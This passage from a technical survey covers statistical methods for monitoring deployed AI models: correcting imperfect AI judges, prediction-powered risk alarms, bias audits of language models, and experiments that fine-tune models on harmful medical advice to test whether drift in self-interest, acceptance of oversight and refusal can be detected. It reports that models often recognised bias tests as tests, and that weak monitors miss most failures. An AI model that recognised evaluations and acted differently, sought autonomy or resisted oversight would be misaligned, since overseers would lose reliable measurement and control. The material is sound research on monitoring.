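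Confidence is more useful for ranking. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, ran five models on long web-research tasks and found that a successful run ended with higher confidence than a failed one about 85% of the time. Halfway through a run, no signal they tried exceeded 60% on average, partly because agents often drop one line of search and start another. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' confidence can rank their work but needs recalibration before it is read as a probability.

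An operator could have people start by checking the outputs the system is least confident in. This would find mistakes but wouldn't measure how common they are overall, because the error rate among those outputs will be higher than among all outputs.

### Correcting an AI judge

An operator can also have an AI judge read every output and flag those that look faulty. Some flags will be wrong, and the judge will miss some faults. Write $p$ for the share of outputs that are really faulty and $q$ for the share that the judge flags. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of faulty outputs that it flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of sound outputs that it flags. Flags come from both groups:

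$$q = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges in the same way.

The correction works well when failures are common, but when they are rare it depends on a very precise estimate of the FPR. Suppose the judge flags 1.1% of outputs, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The corrected failure rate is 0.1/89, or about 0.11%. If the FPR is really 1.1%, the corrected rate is zero, and if it is 0.9%, the rate is 0.22%. The operator needs human labels for about 38,000 sound outputs to estimate an FPR of about 1% to within 0.1 percentage points.

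Most of the flags will also be wrong. The next table shows what the same judge, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, would flag in 100,000 conversations.

| Failure rate | Failures | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

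Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it also affects the graders that developers use to forecast misbehaviour before release. People can read the thousand or so flagged conversations and discard the false flags, after which the FPR no longer matters, but they still won't know how many failures the judge missed. Estimating the TPR requires a collection of real failures, but at a failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about one. A tester can write faulty conversations, but those may be easier for the judge to detect.

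The TPR can be very low in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that, in a production system of agents that handle transactions, the judge detected about a fifth of the known failure patterns. With a TPR of 20% and no false positives, a flagged rate of 1% means that 5% of outputs are faulty. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the failure rate from a flagged rate of zero.

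Studies that use the correction often estimate the judge's error rates from small samples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a classifier that decided whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The study included this uncertainty in its confidence intervals. The correction also required assuming that the same error rates applied across all 65,704 pairs.

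*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that an analyst can reuse a judge's error rates for another model only if the judge makes the same errors on both. That assumption is harder to defend after a model update, because the newer model's mistakes may be less obvious to the judge.

### When a judge is worse than none

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to use an imperfect judge to certify that a failure rate is below a limit $\alpha$. A model that fails exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of

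$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha.$$

The operator has only estimates of the TPR and FPR, from $n_1$ faulty and $n_0$ sound outputs that people have labelled, and has the judge label another $n_J$ outputs. To keep the chance of certifying a bad model near 5%, the flagged rate must be below

$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}.$$

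With a limit of 5%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and 400 human labels, 20 of them for faulty outputs, $\alpha'$ is 9.25%. If the judge evaluates 10,000 outputs, $c$ is 7.4%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 2.8%. Judging a million outputs would barely change $c$, because about 85% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the FPR.

The operator would do better using the 400 human labels without the judge, and could then certify a model with a measured failure rate of up to 3.2%. A judge with an FPR of 1% would be worth using, because it would raise this limit to 3.8%. Feng and colleagues prove a general condition for when the judge helps, and it gets harder to meet as failures become rarer. They also warn that their formula relies on a normal approximation that may be inaccurate for rare failures.

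### Error bars that are too short

According to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Miller (2024) set out how to put error bars on evaluation results and explained why comparing two models question by question on the same test detects smaller differences than comparing their averages. An ordinary error bar covers chance variation in which questions the tester chose. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) argues that it should also cover the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt.

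Leaving out the smaller terms, the variance of an average score over $N$ questions and $M$ judges is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}}{M}.$$

Adding questions does not reduce the second term. Suppose scores vary by 30 points between questions and by 2 points between judges, both measured as standard deviations. With 2,000 questions and one judge, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points, which is 68% smaller than the 2.1 points we get when we include variation between judges.

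Messing found gaps of this size in practice. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Messing also built 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and prompt, using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. With 2,000 matches, only 78% of the intervals contained the average across all the judges and prompts. Coverage was better with 100 matches, because adding data narrowed the intervals but left them centered on the wrong number.

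On 141 items from a safety benchmark, differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance. Using three judges and three prompt wordings would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. But averaging several judges can't remove a mistake they all make, so the operator still needs human labels to check the judges.

Monitoring is easier than certification in one respect. If the judge's error rates stay the same, comparing two months removes the FPR from the numerator:

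$$p_2 - p_1 = \frac{q_2 - q_1}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

A rise in the flagged rate from 1.1% to 1.3% means the failure rate rose by about 0.22 percentage points, whether the false positive rate is 0.9% or 1.1%. Kaplan makes a similar argument for comparing a model before and after a change, except when the change affects only failures the judge can't detect. The operator also has to keep the judge fixed, which may be impossible if another company hosts it.

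### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need fixed error rates. People label a small random sample of current outputs, and the judge labels both that sample and many more. The estimate starts from the judge's failure rate on the large set and adds the judge's average error on the small one:

$$\hat{R} = \hat{q}_{\text{large}} + \left(\hat{p}_{\text{small}} - \hat{q}_{\text{small}}\right).$$

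Suppose the judge flags 8% of 10,000 outputs. In a separate sample of 200, people find 24 faulty outputs (12%) and the judge flags 18 (9%), including 16 of those 24. The judge's rate in the sample was 3 points too low, so adding 3 points to the 8% gives an estimate of 11%. Its standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the human labels alone. To get the same precision without a judge, people would have to label about 420 outputs instead of 200.

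The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is bad, as long as the small sample is drawn at random from the same outputs. User complaints aren't a random sample, because people complain mostly about bad answers. A poor judge adds noise, so analysts multiply both of the judge's terms by a weight $\eta$, which they can lower towards zero. In most of their experiments, Feng and colleagues found this method more powerful than their own test, though it reveals less about the judge's errors.

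Judge labels help less when failures are rare. If a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and 10% of outputs are failures, even unlimited judge labels can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most 80%. Each human label then provides as much information as five would without the judge. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the maximum reduction is only 7%, because most of the judge's flags are false positives.

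### An alarm with a limited false alarm rate

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses these estimates to monitor a model continuously. It extends supervised risk monitoring, a 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that uses only human labels.

Risk here means average loss, for example the share of answers that are wrong. Let $R_0$ be the risk under normal conditions and $R_t$ the risk at step $t$. The monitor follows the running risk, the average over all steps so far:

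$$\bar{R}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} R_s.$$

A shift counts as harmful once $\bar{R}_t$ exceeds $R_0 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the increase the operator will tolerate. The operator can't observe either risk directly, so has to bound both.

For the normal risk, the monitor takes the error rate on $n_0$ labelled cases and adds a margin. One option comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

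$$U_0 = \hat{R}_0 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_S)}{2n_0}}.$$

The true $R_0$ is above $U_0$ with a probability of at most $\delta_S$. With 1,000 cases and $\delta_S$ at 5%, the margin is 3.9 points. For the running risk, the monitor subtracts a margin from the measured average to get a lower bound $L_t$. This margin shrinks as labels accumulate, but it has to be wide enough that the chance of $L_t$ ever exceeding the true running risk, at any step, is at most $\delta_T$. The monitor raises an alarm when

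$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon.$$

To see why false alarms are limited, suppose that no harmful shift has occurred and that both bounds hold. Then

$$L_t \le \bar{R}_t \le R_0 + \varepsilon \le U_0 + \varepsilon,$$

and there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires one of the bounds to fail, which has a probability of at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$ over the whole life of the monitor. An ordinary drift test that an operator repeats daily has no such limit.

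Prediction-powered risk monitoring keeps the alarm rule and replaces both measured risks with prediction-powered estimates. At each step the monitor sets the weight $\eta$ from earlier data only, which keeps the estimates unbiased, so the limit on false alarms holds by the same argument. An ordinary measured error rate lies between 0 and 1, but a prediction-powered one can lie between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, and this wider range requires a wider margin. The method is faster only if the judge reduces the variance enough to offset the wider margin.

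Zhang and colleagues tested both monitors on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from standard benchmarks. Each step supplied one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200 they mixed in harder questions, which a larger model had also got wrong. The running risk crossed the limit at step 280. The supervised monitor raised its alarm at about step 530 and the prediction-powered one at about step 500.

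The judge's labels shortened the delay modestly, from 250 steps to 220, and the operator would have needed about 500 human labels by the time of the alarm. A better judge, GPT-4.1, helped more, and the alarm came at about step 450. False alarms stayed below the target, but the experiments generally allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. The questions had known answers, so the experiment does not show how well people could label discharge summaries.

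Zhang and colleagues also used an image classifier to test a monitor that had no human labels. Such a monitor has to rely on assumptions about how the model's own signals relate to its errors. The risk crossed the limit at step 600. The monitors with human labels raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800, but the monitor without them never raised one.

### Sudden changes late in use

A running average responds slowly to a change that comes after a long good period. Suppose the risk is normal for $T$ steps and then rises by $\Delta$ for good. After $s$ more steps, the running risk is above normal by $s\Delta/(T+s)$. It crosses the limit when

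$$s > \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta - \varepsilon}\,T.$$

Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 10% to 30% and the operator tolerates an increase of 5 points. Even if the operator measures every error perfectly, the running risk crosses the limit only after a further third of the time the model had been in use before the jump. That takes 10 days if the jump comes after 30 days, and about four months if it comes after a year. If the error rate instead rose to 16% after a year, the running risk would take five years to cross the limit. The margin for sampling error delays the alarm further.

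A running average is a poor fit for a language model whose provider may replace it overnight, because results from the old model dilute those from the new one. The operator can restart the average after each announced update, or on a fixed schedule in case of unannounced ones, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Four monitors a year, each with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, have up to a 20% chance of raising at least one. Zhang and colleagues chose the running average because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration, and they point to other methods that test the current risk at each step. Those methods avoid the dilution by old data, but they still need labelled answers from after the change.

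## Tests for bias, from scored decisions to open conversation

Even a precisely measured overall error rate can hide differences between groups, as it did with the loan model. Statisticians have several definitions of equal treatment for such models. These definitions apply almost unchanged when a language model scores people, but they are much harder to use when it talks to people or does tasks for them.

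### Definitions that conflict

Write $\hat{Y}=1$ if the model flags a borrower as likely to default, $Y=1$ if the borrower does default, and $G$ for the borrower's group. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b).$$

Equalised odds requires the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR) in each group:

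$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1.$$

Calibration within groups requires the risk score $S$ behind the flag to match the actual default rate in each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=b) = s.$$

If the model gives a flag but no score, the corresponding requirement is equal precision, meaning that flagged borrowers default at the same rate in both groups.

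Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 borrowers, and 200 default in group A and 100 in group B. The bank has fixed its threshold for group A and is choosing one for group B.

| | Share flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Group B, low threshold | 20% | 68% | 14.7% | 34% |
| Group B, middle threshold | 15% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Group B, high threshold | 7.5% | 45% | 3.3% | 60% |

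The low threshold achieves demographic parity, the middle one equalised odds and the high one equal precision. Each of them breaks the other two requirements. A better model would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect, because precision depends on the share of borrowers who default, $p$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}.$$

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different values of $p$, their precision has to differ unless the FPR is zero. For the same reason, most of an AI judge's flags are wrong when failures are rare. A perfect model would satisfy equalised odds and calibration, but it would still flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, credit Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) with showing that real systems cannot satisfy such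 definitions together, even approximately. The bank therefore has to decide which kind of inequality matters most, and it cannot settle that by testing.

### Screening job applicants

When an employer asks a language model whether to interview someone, the answer is yes or no, so the definitions apply directly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 6,006 real job postings. For each posting, they wrote four pairs of fictitious applicants. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model saw one applicant at a time and decided whether to offer a phone interview.

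Only pairs that receive different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference is 510 of 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs with different answers would be equally likely to favor either applicant, and a split this lopsided would be practically impossible. An earlier field experiment with human recruiters at large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

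None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in the small Llama 3.1 8B. Two of those nine results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Most of the newer models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender.

This design measures demographic parity. It can't measure equalised odds or calibration directly, because nobody hired these applicants to find out who would have done the job well. But the applicants in each pair are equally qualified, so the two groups have equal base rates and the conflict in the loan example disappears. A gap in callbacks then implies a gap in the TPR, the FPR or both. Equal callback rates don't imply that the TPRs and FPRs are equal, since a model could accept more of the strong applicants and fewer of the weak ones in one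 group. Real applicants don't come in matched pairs, so a model that passes this test may still produce unequal callback rates when an employer uses it.

The result of a bias test can also depend on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in versions for men and women from six ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1% to 2.8%, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. However, the versions differed in more than names, describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", for example. In a follow-up with otherwise identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still led to higher estimates from three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but from only one playing a senior recruiter.

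Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only the names in requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and found very little difference between groups. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to that of any group. Employers can address this order effect by shuffling the list.

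Their study also shows a weakness of the obvious test, in which a model ranks identical applications under different names. The models tied the candidates every time, but they also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore spread the names across applications of varying quality so that no single request looked like a test, and the share fell to 2%. All their ranking results come from these disguised requests.

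### Comparing more than two groups

Auditors often report the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of several groups. Language models vary from run to run, so some gap will appear by chance, and it grows with the number of groups. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, work out by how much. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, two runs of the same prompt differ by $1.13\sigma$ on average, while the range of six runs averages $2.53\sigma$. An auditor who compares a six-group gap with the difference between two repeated runs will therefore get a ratio of about

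$$\frac{2.53}{1.13} \approx 2.25$$

when there is no bias at all. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft, where they took a ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias.

Comparing the gap with the range of six noisy runs fixes this, as does a permutation test that shuffles the group labels within each set of matched profiles. The permutation test has to use the gap between the groups' average scores. Shuffling labels can't change the highest and lowest scores within a set, so a test based on that range would never detect anything.

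With these corrections, Morla and colleagues analysed 7,909 decisions by four models. The permutation test detected differences only in hiring, in four combinations of model and prompt. The differences were small, at 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the noise between runs, and White men's names scored lowest in all four.

### Changing the user's name in a conversation

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) point out in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* that demographic parity applies only where there is a classification decision. Chatbots mostly don't choose between people, and someone who asks for a story or help with a CV receives text. Their OpenAI study instead measured whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names, which it can store in its memory.

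They took the opening messages of real chats and generated replies to each under different stored names, changing nothing else. They didn't replay whole conversations, because a different first reply would have changed what the user wrote next.

A second language model then assessed whether giving one reply in each pair to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. The researchers had to hide which reply belonged to which name, because otherwise the model labelled almost any difference as harmful, and often did so even after they swapped the names.

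Some stereotyped pairs arise by luck. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks each meaning half the time regardless of the name, a quarter of the pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter will do the reverse. The study's measure subtracts one rate from the other:

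$$H = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reverse stereotype}).$$

In this example $H$ is zero, as it should be.

For gender, $H$ was below 0.1% on randomly chosen English prompts and highest on open-ended tasks. On requests to write a story, $H$ exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Across four models, bias was 3 to 12 times larger before the final stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning to steer a model towards preferred answers. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in the quality of replies. The judge agreed closely with human raters about gender stereotypes but less well about racial ones, so the results on race are less reliable.

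In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether other signs of a user's identity give the same result as a name. They used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models, including GPT-5.2, for medical, salary and legal advice. They indicated the user's race through a name, African American English, earlier chats or an explicit statement, and measured how much each cue changed each answer compared with the answer given without a cue.

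The movements for Black and White users were almost the same when the type of cue was the same, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between two different cues to the same race was only 0.66. The answers therefore depended more on the type of cue than on the user's race.

A correlation can't detect a gap that is the same for every question, so Tonneau and colleagues also compared average outcomes. Names and earlier chats produced little or no gap, but dialect and explicit statements often produced one. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the gap favoured Black users with some cues and White users with others. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) similarly found more bias with very explicit cues than with subtle ones. A name-swap test can therefore miss bias that other cues trigger, and an operator whose users write in different dialects needs to test dialects too.

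### Agents that act over many steps

Few researchers have measured how agents treat different groups of people over many steps. AgentFairBench has conditions meant to resemble an agent's work, such as a debate between two reviewers or a request for more information. But each condition is a single call to the model, and no tools are run.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) applies demographic parity to actions. GPT-5.4 agents played characters from different groups, 20 per group, and each chose between two actions in an everyday situation. If there are six groups and half of all characters choose a given action, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 28 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups, so the study tests each gap against simulations without bias. The study measures how a model portrays the behavior of a group's members,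 not how an agent treats those people when it works for them.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing that. Agents built on nine models carried out 74 tasks in a web browser, while a language model played the users and rewrote each request in character. The agents met 69% of the requirements when they received the original instructions, 50% when the user was an expert and 40% when the user was aged 65 to 84.

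These gaps may reflect more than bias, because the simulated users asked for different things. Older users might leave out a detail, or tell the agent to check with them before sending anything, and the scoring could count the resulting pause as a failure. The older users also had less education and lower incomes than the experts. The study did not compare users by race or gender. Still, an operator who tested only the original instructions would have overestimated how well the agents serve every group.

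For agents with a specialised job, researchers can also examine how the agent reaches its conclusions. *DUCX* (2026) studied agents that use several tools to read chest X-rays. It compared the order in which the agents used the tools, and how often they hedged their conclusions, across patient groups. Both differed between groups, and the size of the differences depended heavily on the underlying model.

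Such checks matter because small gaps can add up. Suppose an agent screens applicants in ten independent steps, each of which passes 95% of one group and 93% of another. About 60% of the first group pass all ten, compared with 48% of the second. The final gap is more than eleven points, but someone testing any single step would have to detect a gap of only two points.

Systems of several agents are even harder to predict. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) describes three models whose accuracy differed between groups by at most 11.5 points when each worked alone, but by more than 13 points when they worked together. In a test with a few hundred cases, that increase could be due to chance. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that little is known about whether interaction between agents makes unfairness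 better or worse. Until more is known, testing each agent separately can't replace testing the whole system.

### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model can't be fair, at least by the definitions researchers developed for models with a single task. Demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration all refer to a particular decision about a particular population, such as loan applicants in one city, and a general-purpose model isn't limited to one decision or one population. They cite a 2021 result by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every data distribution it might be applied to.

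Different uses of a model can also have opposite requirements. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, but a medical assistant may need to know that a patient is pregnant. Removing information about gender from the model would help with lending but harm the medical use. A developer also can't solve the problem by deleting such information from the training text, because a language model can often infer a person's age, location and gender from other things they write. Even a system built from fair components can be unfair, so a developer can't certify a model and leave the rest to its customers.

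Anthis and colleagues reach a less drastic conclusion than their title suggests. They acknowledge that their argument isn't a mathematical proof and that new definitions might avoid the problem, and they recommend testing models in specific contexts. Lechner's result also covers credit models, and banks respond by validating a model on their own applicants. A hospital that uses a language model to screen nurses can calculate the same metrics as the bank, because it makes a specific decision about a specific population and eventually learns how well the nurses it hired do their jobs. Like the bank, it doesn't learn how the applicants it rejected would have done.

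OpenAI's study cites the impossibility argument and uses a different kind of fairness definition. Name-swap tests need no base rates or correct answers, so they can cover many tasks at once. But the 66 tasks in that study accounted for only about a third of users' prompts. Equal treatment is also a weak standard, because a chatbot that gives everyone the same bad advice passes. Anthis and colleagues object that changing a few words is a poor substitute for a different person, who would differ in ways the text doesn't show.

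Their argument therefore rules out certifying a language model as fair in general. An operator can still test individual uses of the model, but nobody can test every use of a popular chatbot.

### When nobody knows the user's group

Monitoring for bias in real use requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Chatbot operators usually don't know, and many users wouldn't want them to. In 2024 ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

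An operator can guess people's groups from their names, but wrong guesses make bias look smaller. Suppose a share $a$ of the people assigned to one group belong to the other, and a share $b$ the other way round. If the mistakes are unrelated to how the model treats people, the measured gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (1 - a - b)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

If 20% of the people assigned to each group belong to the other, a true gap of 5 points looks like 3, and the operator needs almost three times as many people to detect it. The errors may well also be related to how the model treats people, because those with names typical of their group are easier to classify, and a model that reacts to names may treat them differently from everyone else.

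Even an organisation that knows its applicants may be unable to trace a gap to its source. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff turn each vacancy into search terms and a software platform ranks the candidates. Nobody records which search terms the staff chose, and the agency can't see how the ranking works. An audit's findings also depend on which groups it compares. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of public employment services in which overall parity between men and women could hide gaps by age and salary level.

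### Benchmarks that disagree

Testing with a public benchmark doesn't require data about real users. One of the best known, BBQ, describes two people from different groups and asks which one did something, such as use drugs. Often the text doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "unknown."

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests, including BBQ, on the same ten models. Eight of the tests detected gender bias related to occupations. BBQ was one of the two that found almost none, because the models nearly always gave the neutral answer.

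The eight tests didn't agree on which models were most biased. Kendall's $W$ measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.07, below the 0.12 that random rankings would have averaged. The direction of bias also differed, with models mostly favouring women when forced to choose between candidates but keeping to male stereotypes when writing freely.

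Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, so noise explains part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. When Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, several tests became more internally consistent but did not agree more with one another, which suggests that they measure different things.

Other studies summarised by Keita and colleagues suggest that benchmarks poorly predict bias in use. Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025) found negligible bias in benchmark answers but pronounced bias in advice on salary negotiations. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions against bias stopped working when realistic details were added to a hiring task, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer choosing a model to screen CVs will learn more from a few thousand matched CVs for its own vacancies than from a benchmark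 score.

### Bias scores after a new release

A test result may not apply to the next version of the model, whichever test an operator uses. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, July 2026) followed four families of open models through three releases each. It tested every release on the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, covering truthfulness, fairness and safety, in three prompt formats.

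From one release to the next, scores moved by 8.0 points on average, compared with 2.2 points in simulations where nothing had changed. Nineteen of the 40 changes were declines. The fairness scores were the most volatile, mainly because of BBQ, where a higher score is better:

| Model family | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 40.8% | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen | 40.7% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
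| Mistral | 49.7% | 56.2% | 61.3% |
| Gemma | 31.7% | 30.3% | 65.0% |

BBQ scores changed by an average of 14.6 points per release, and scores on CrowS-Pairs, the other fairness benchmark, changed by 4.5. This version of BBQ includes questions whose answers are in the text, so a model's score can rise because its reading comprehension has improved, even if it is no less biased.

The models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues altered four of the five benchmarks to suit chat models. Some releases were larger than their predecessors, but the average change between releases of the same size was still 7.7 points. Fan and colleagues recommend labeling every score with an exact version and date, and repeating the tests after each substantial release.

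Rerunning BBQ might reveal little about today's leading models. They give the neutral answer so consistently that their scores could stay the same between releases even if their treatment of job applicants changed.

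## Experiments that plant a known change and try to detect it

When a model's test scores stay the same after an update, either the model hasn't changed in that respect or the test can't detect the change. An outsider can't tell which, because only the developer knows what the update did. Researchers avoid this problem by changing a model themselves, by a known amount, and then running the test. Such experiments are much needed because, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), many techniques for monitoring AI are new and researchers know little about how well they work.

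### Checking a detector like a scale

Disposition drift is a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or accepting correction. Kaplan checks tests for this drift the way a laboratory checks a scale. The laboratory weighs one object twice, then weighs objects of known mass, and states the smallest difference the scale can detect.

In a null test, the tester runs the same test twice on an unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across many null tests, about one in 20 of the 95% confidence intervals for the difference should exclude zero. A much higher share would mean that the intervals are too narrow.

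Next, the tester trains several versions of the model, each with more harmful material than the last, to find the smallest amount the test can detect. A single heavily altered model would show only that the test can detect a very large change.

The minimum detectable change follows from the standard error (SE) of the comparison:

$$\text{minimum detectable change} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE} = 2.8\,\text{SE}.$$

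A measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a change, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many questions.

Many published results on disposition drift would fail this check. Researchers often compare two rates of misaligned answers, meaning answers contrary to what the model's developers intended, when both rates are below 1%. Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. One well-known evaluation has only eight questions, so asking each one 500 times gives 4,000 replies to only eight independent questions.

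### Fine-tuning on bad medical advice

Kaplan used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Qwen can write out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers, and the user can switch this off. Llama has no separate reasoning phase.

Kaplan fine-tuned both models, meaning trained them further on a narrow set of examples. The set always had the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share with subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Earlier researchers had found that narrow training of this kind can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, so none of the three main sets of test questions was about medicine:

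- Self-interest: does the model decline options that would give it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs? (30 questions, each in six wordings)
- Oversight: does it accept being stopped or modified? (30 questions, each in six wordings)
- Harmful requests: does it refuse them? (35 questions from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, each in one wording)

A larger language model classified each reply as aligned or not. Drift is the change in the share of aligned replies, in percentage points.

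Kaplan mostly compared each version with the one trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning changes a model whatever the examples contain. Training on correct advice alone cut refusals of harmful requests by 31 points on Qwen with reasoning off and by 19 points on Llama. In a comparison with the original models, this loss would have looked like an effect of the harmful answers. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own accurate records should also compare it with the original model, since the hospital needs to know about lost refusals whatever their cause.

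Each comparison pairs a wording's result for one version with the same wording's result for the other. To get a confidence interval, Kaplan drew 30 questions at random with replacement, recalculated the average difference, and repeated this 10,000 times. Drawing whole questions matters because a model tends to answer all six wordings of a question alike, so treating every reply as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

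### How small a change the test can detect

In the null tests, Kaplan ran each of 40 combinations of model version and settings twice. The interval excluded zero for two of the 40 combinations on self-interest, one on oversight and none on harmful requests. These results are as expected, since chance alone should produce about two on each of the three measures.

The smallest drift the test can detect depends on how often the model gives the aligned answer before any change. Qwen with reasoning on gives it to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its answers vary little and the test can detect a drift of about 3 points. Qwen without reasoning (about 85%) and Llama (about 63%) start lower, and the smallest detectable drift for them is 6.5 to 11 points.

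The harmful-request questions are much less sensitive, and the smallest drop they can detect is 11 to 23 points. A model that started complying with an extra tenth of harmful requests would probably still pass. At the same noise level, detecting a 5-point drop would take about 170 to 760 questions instead of 35.

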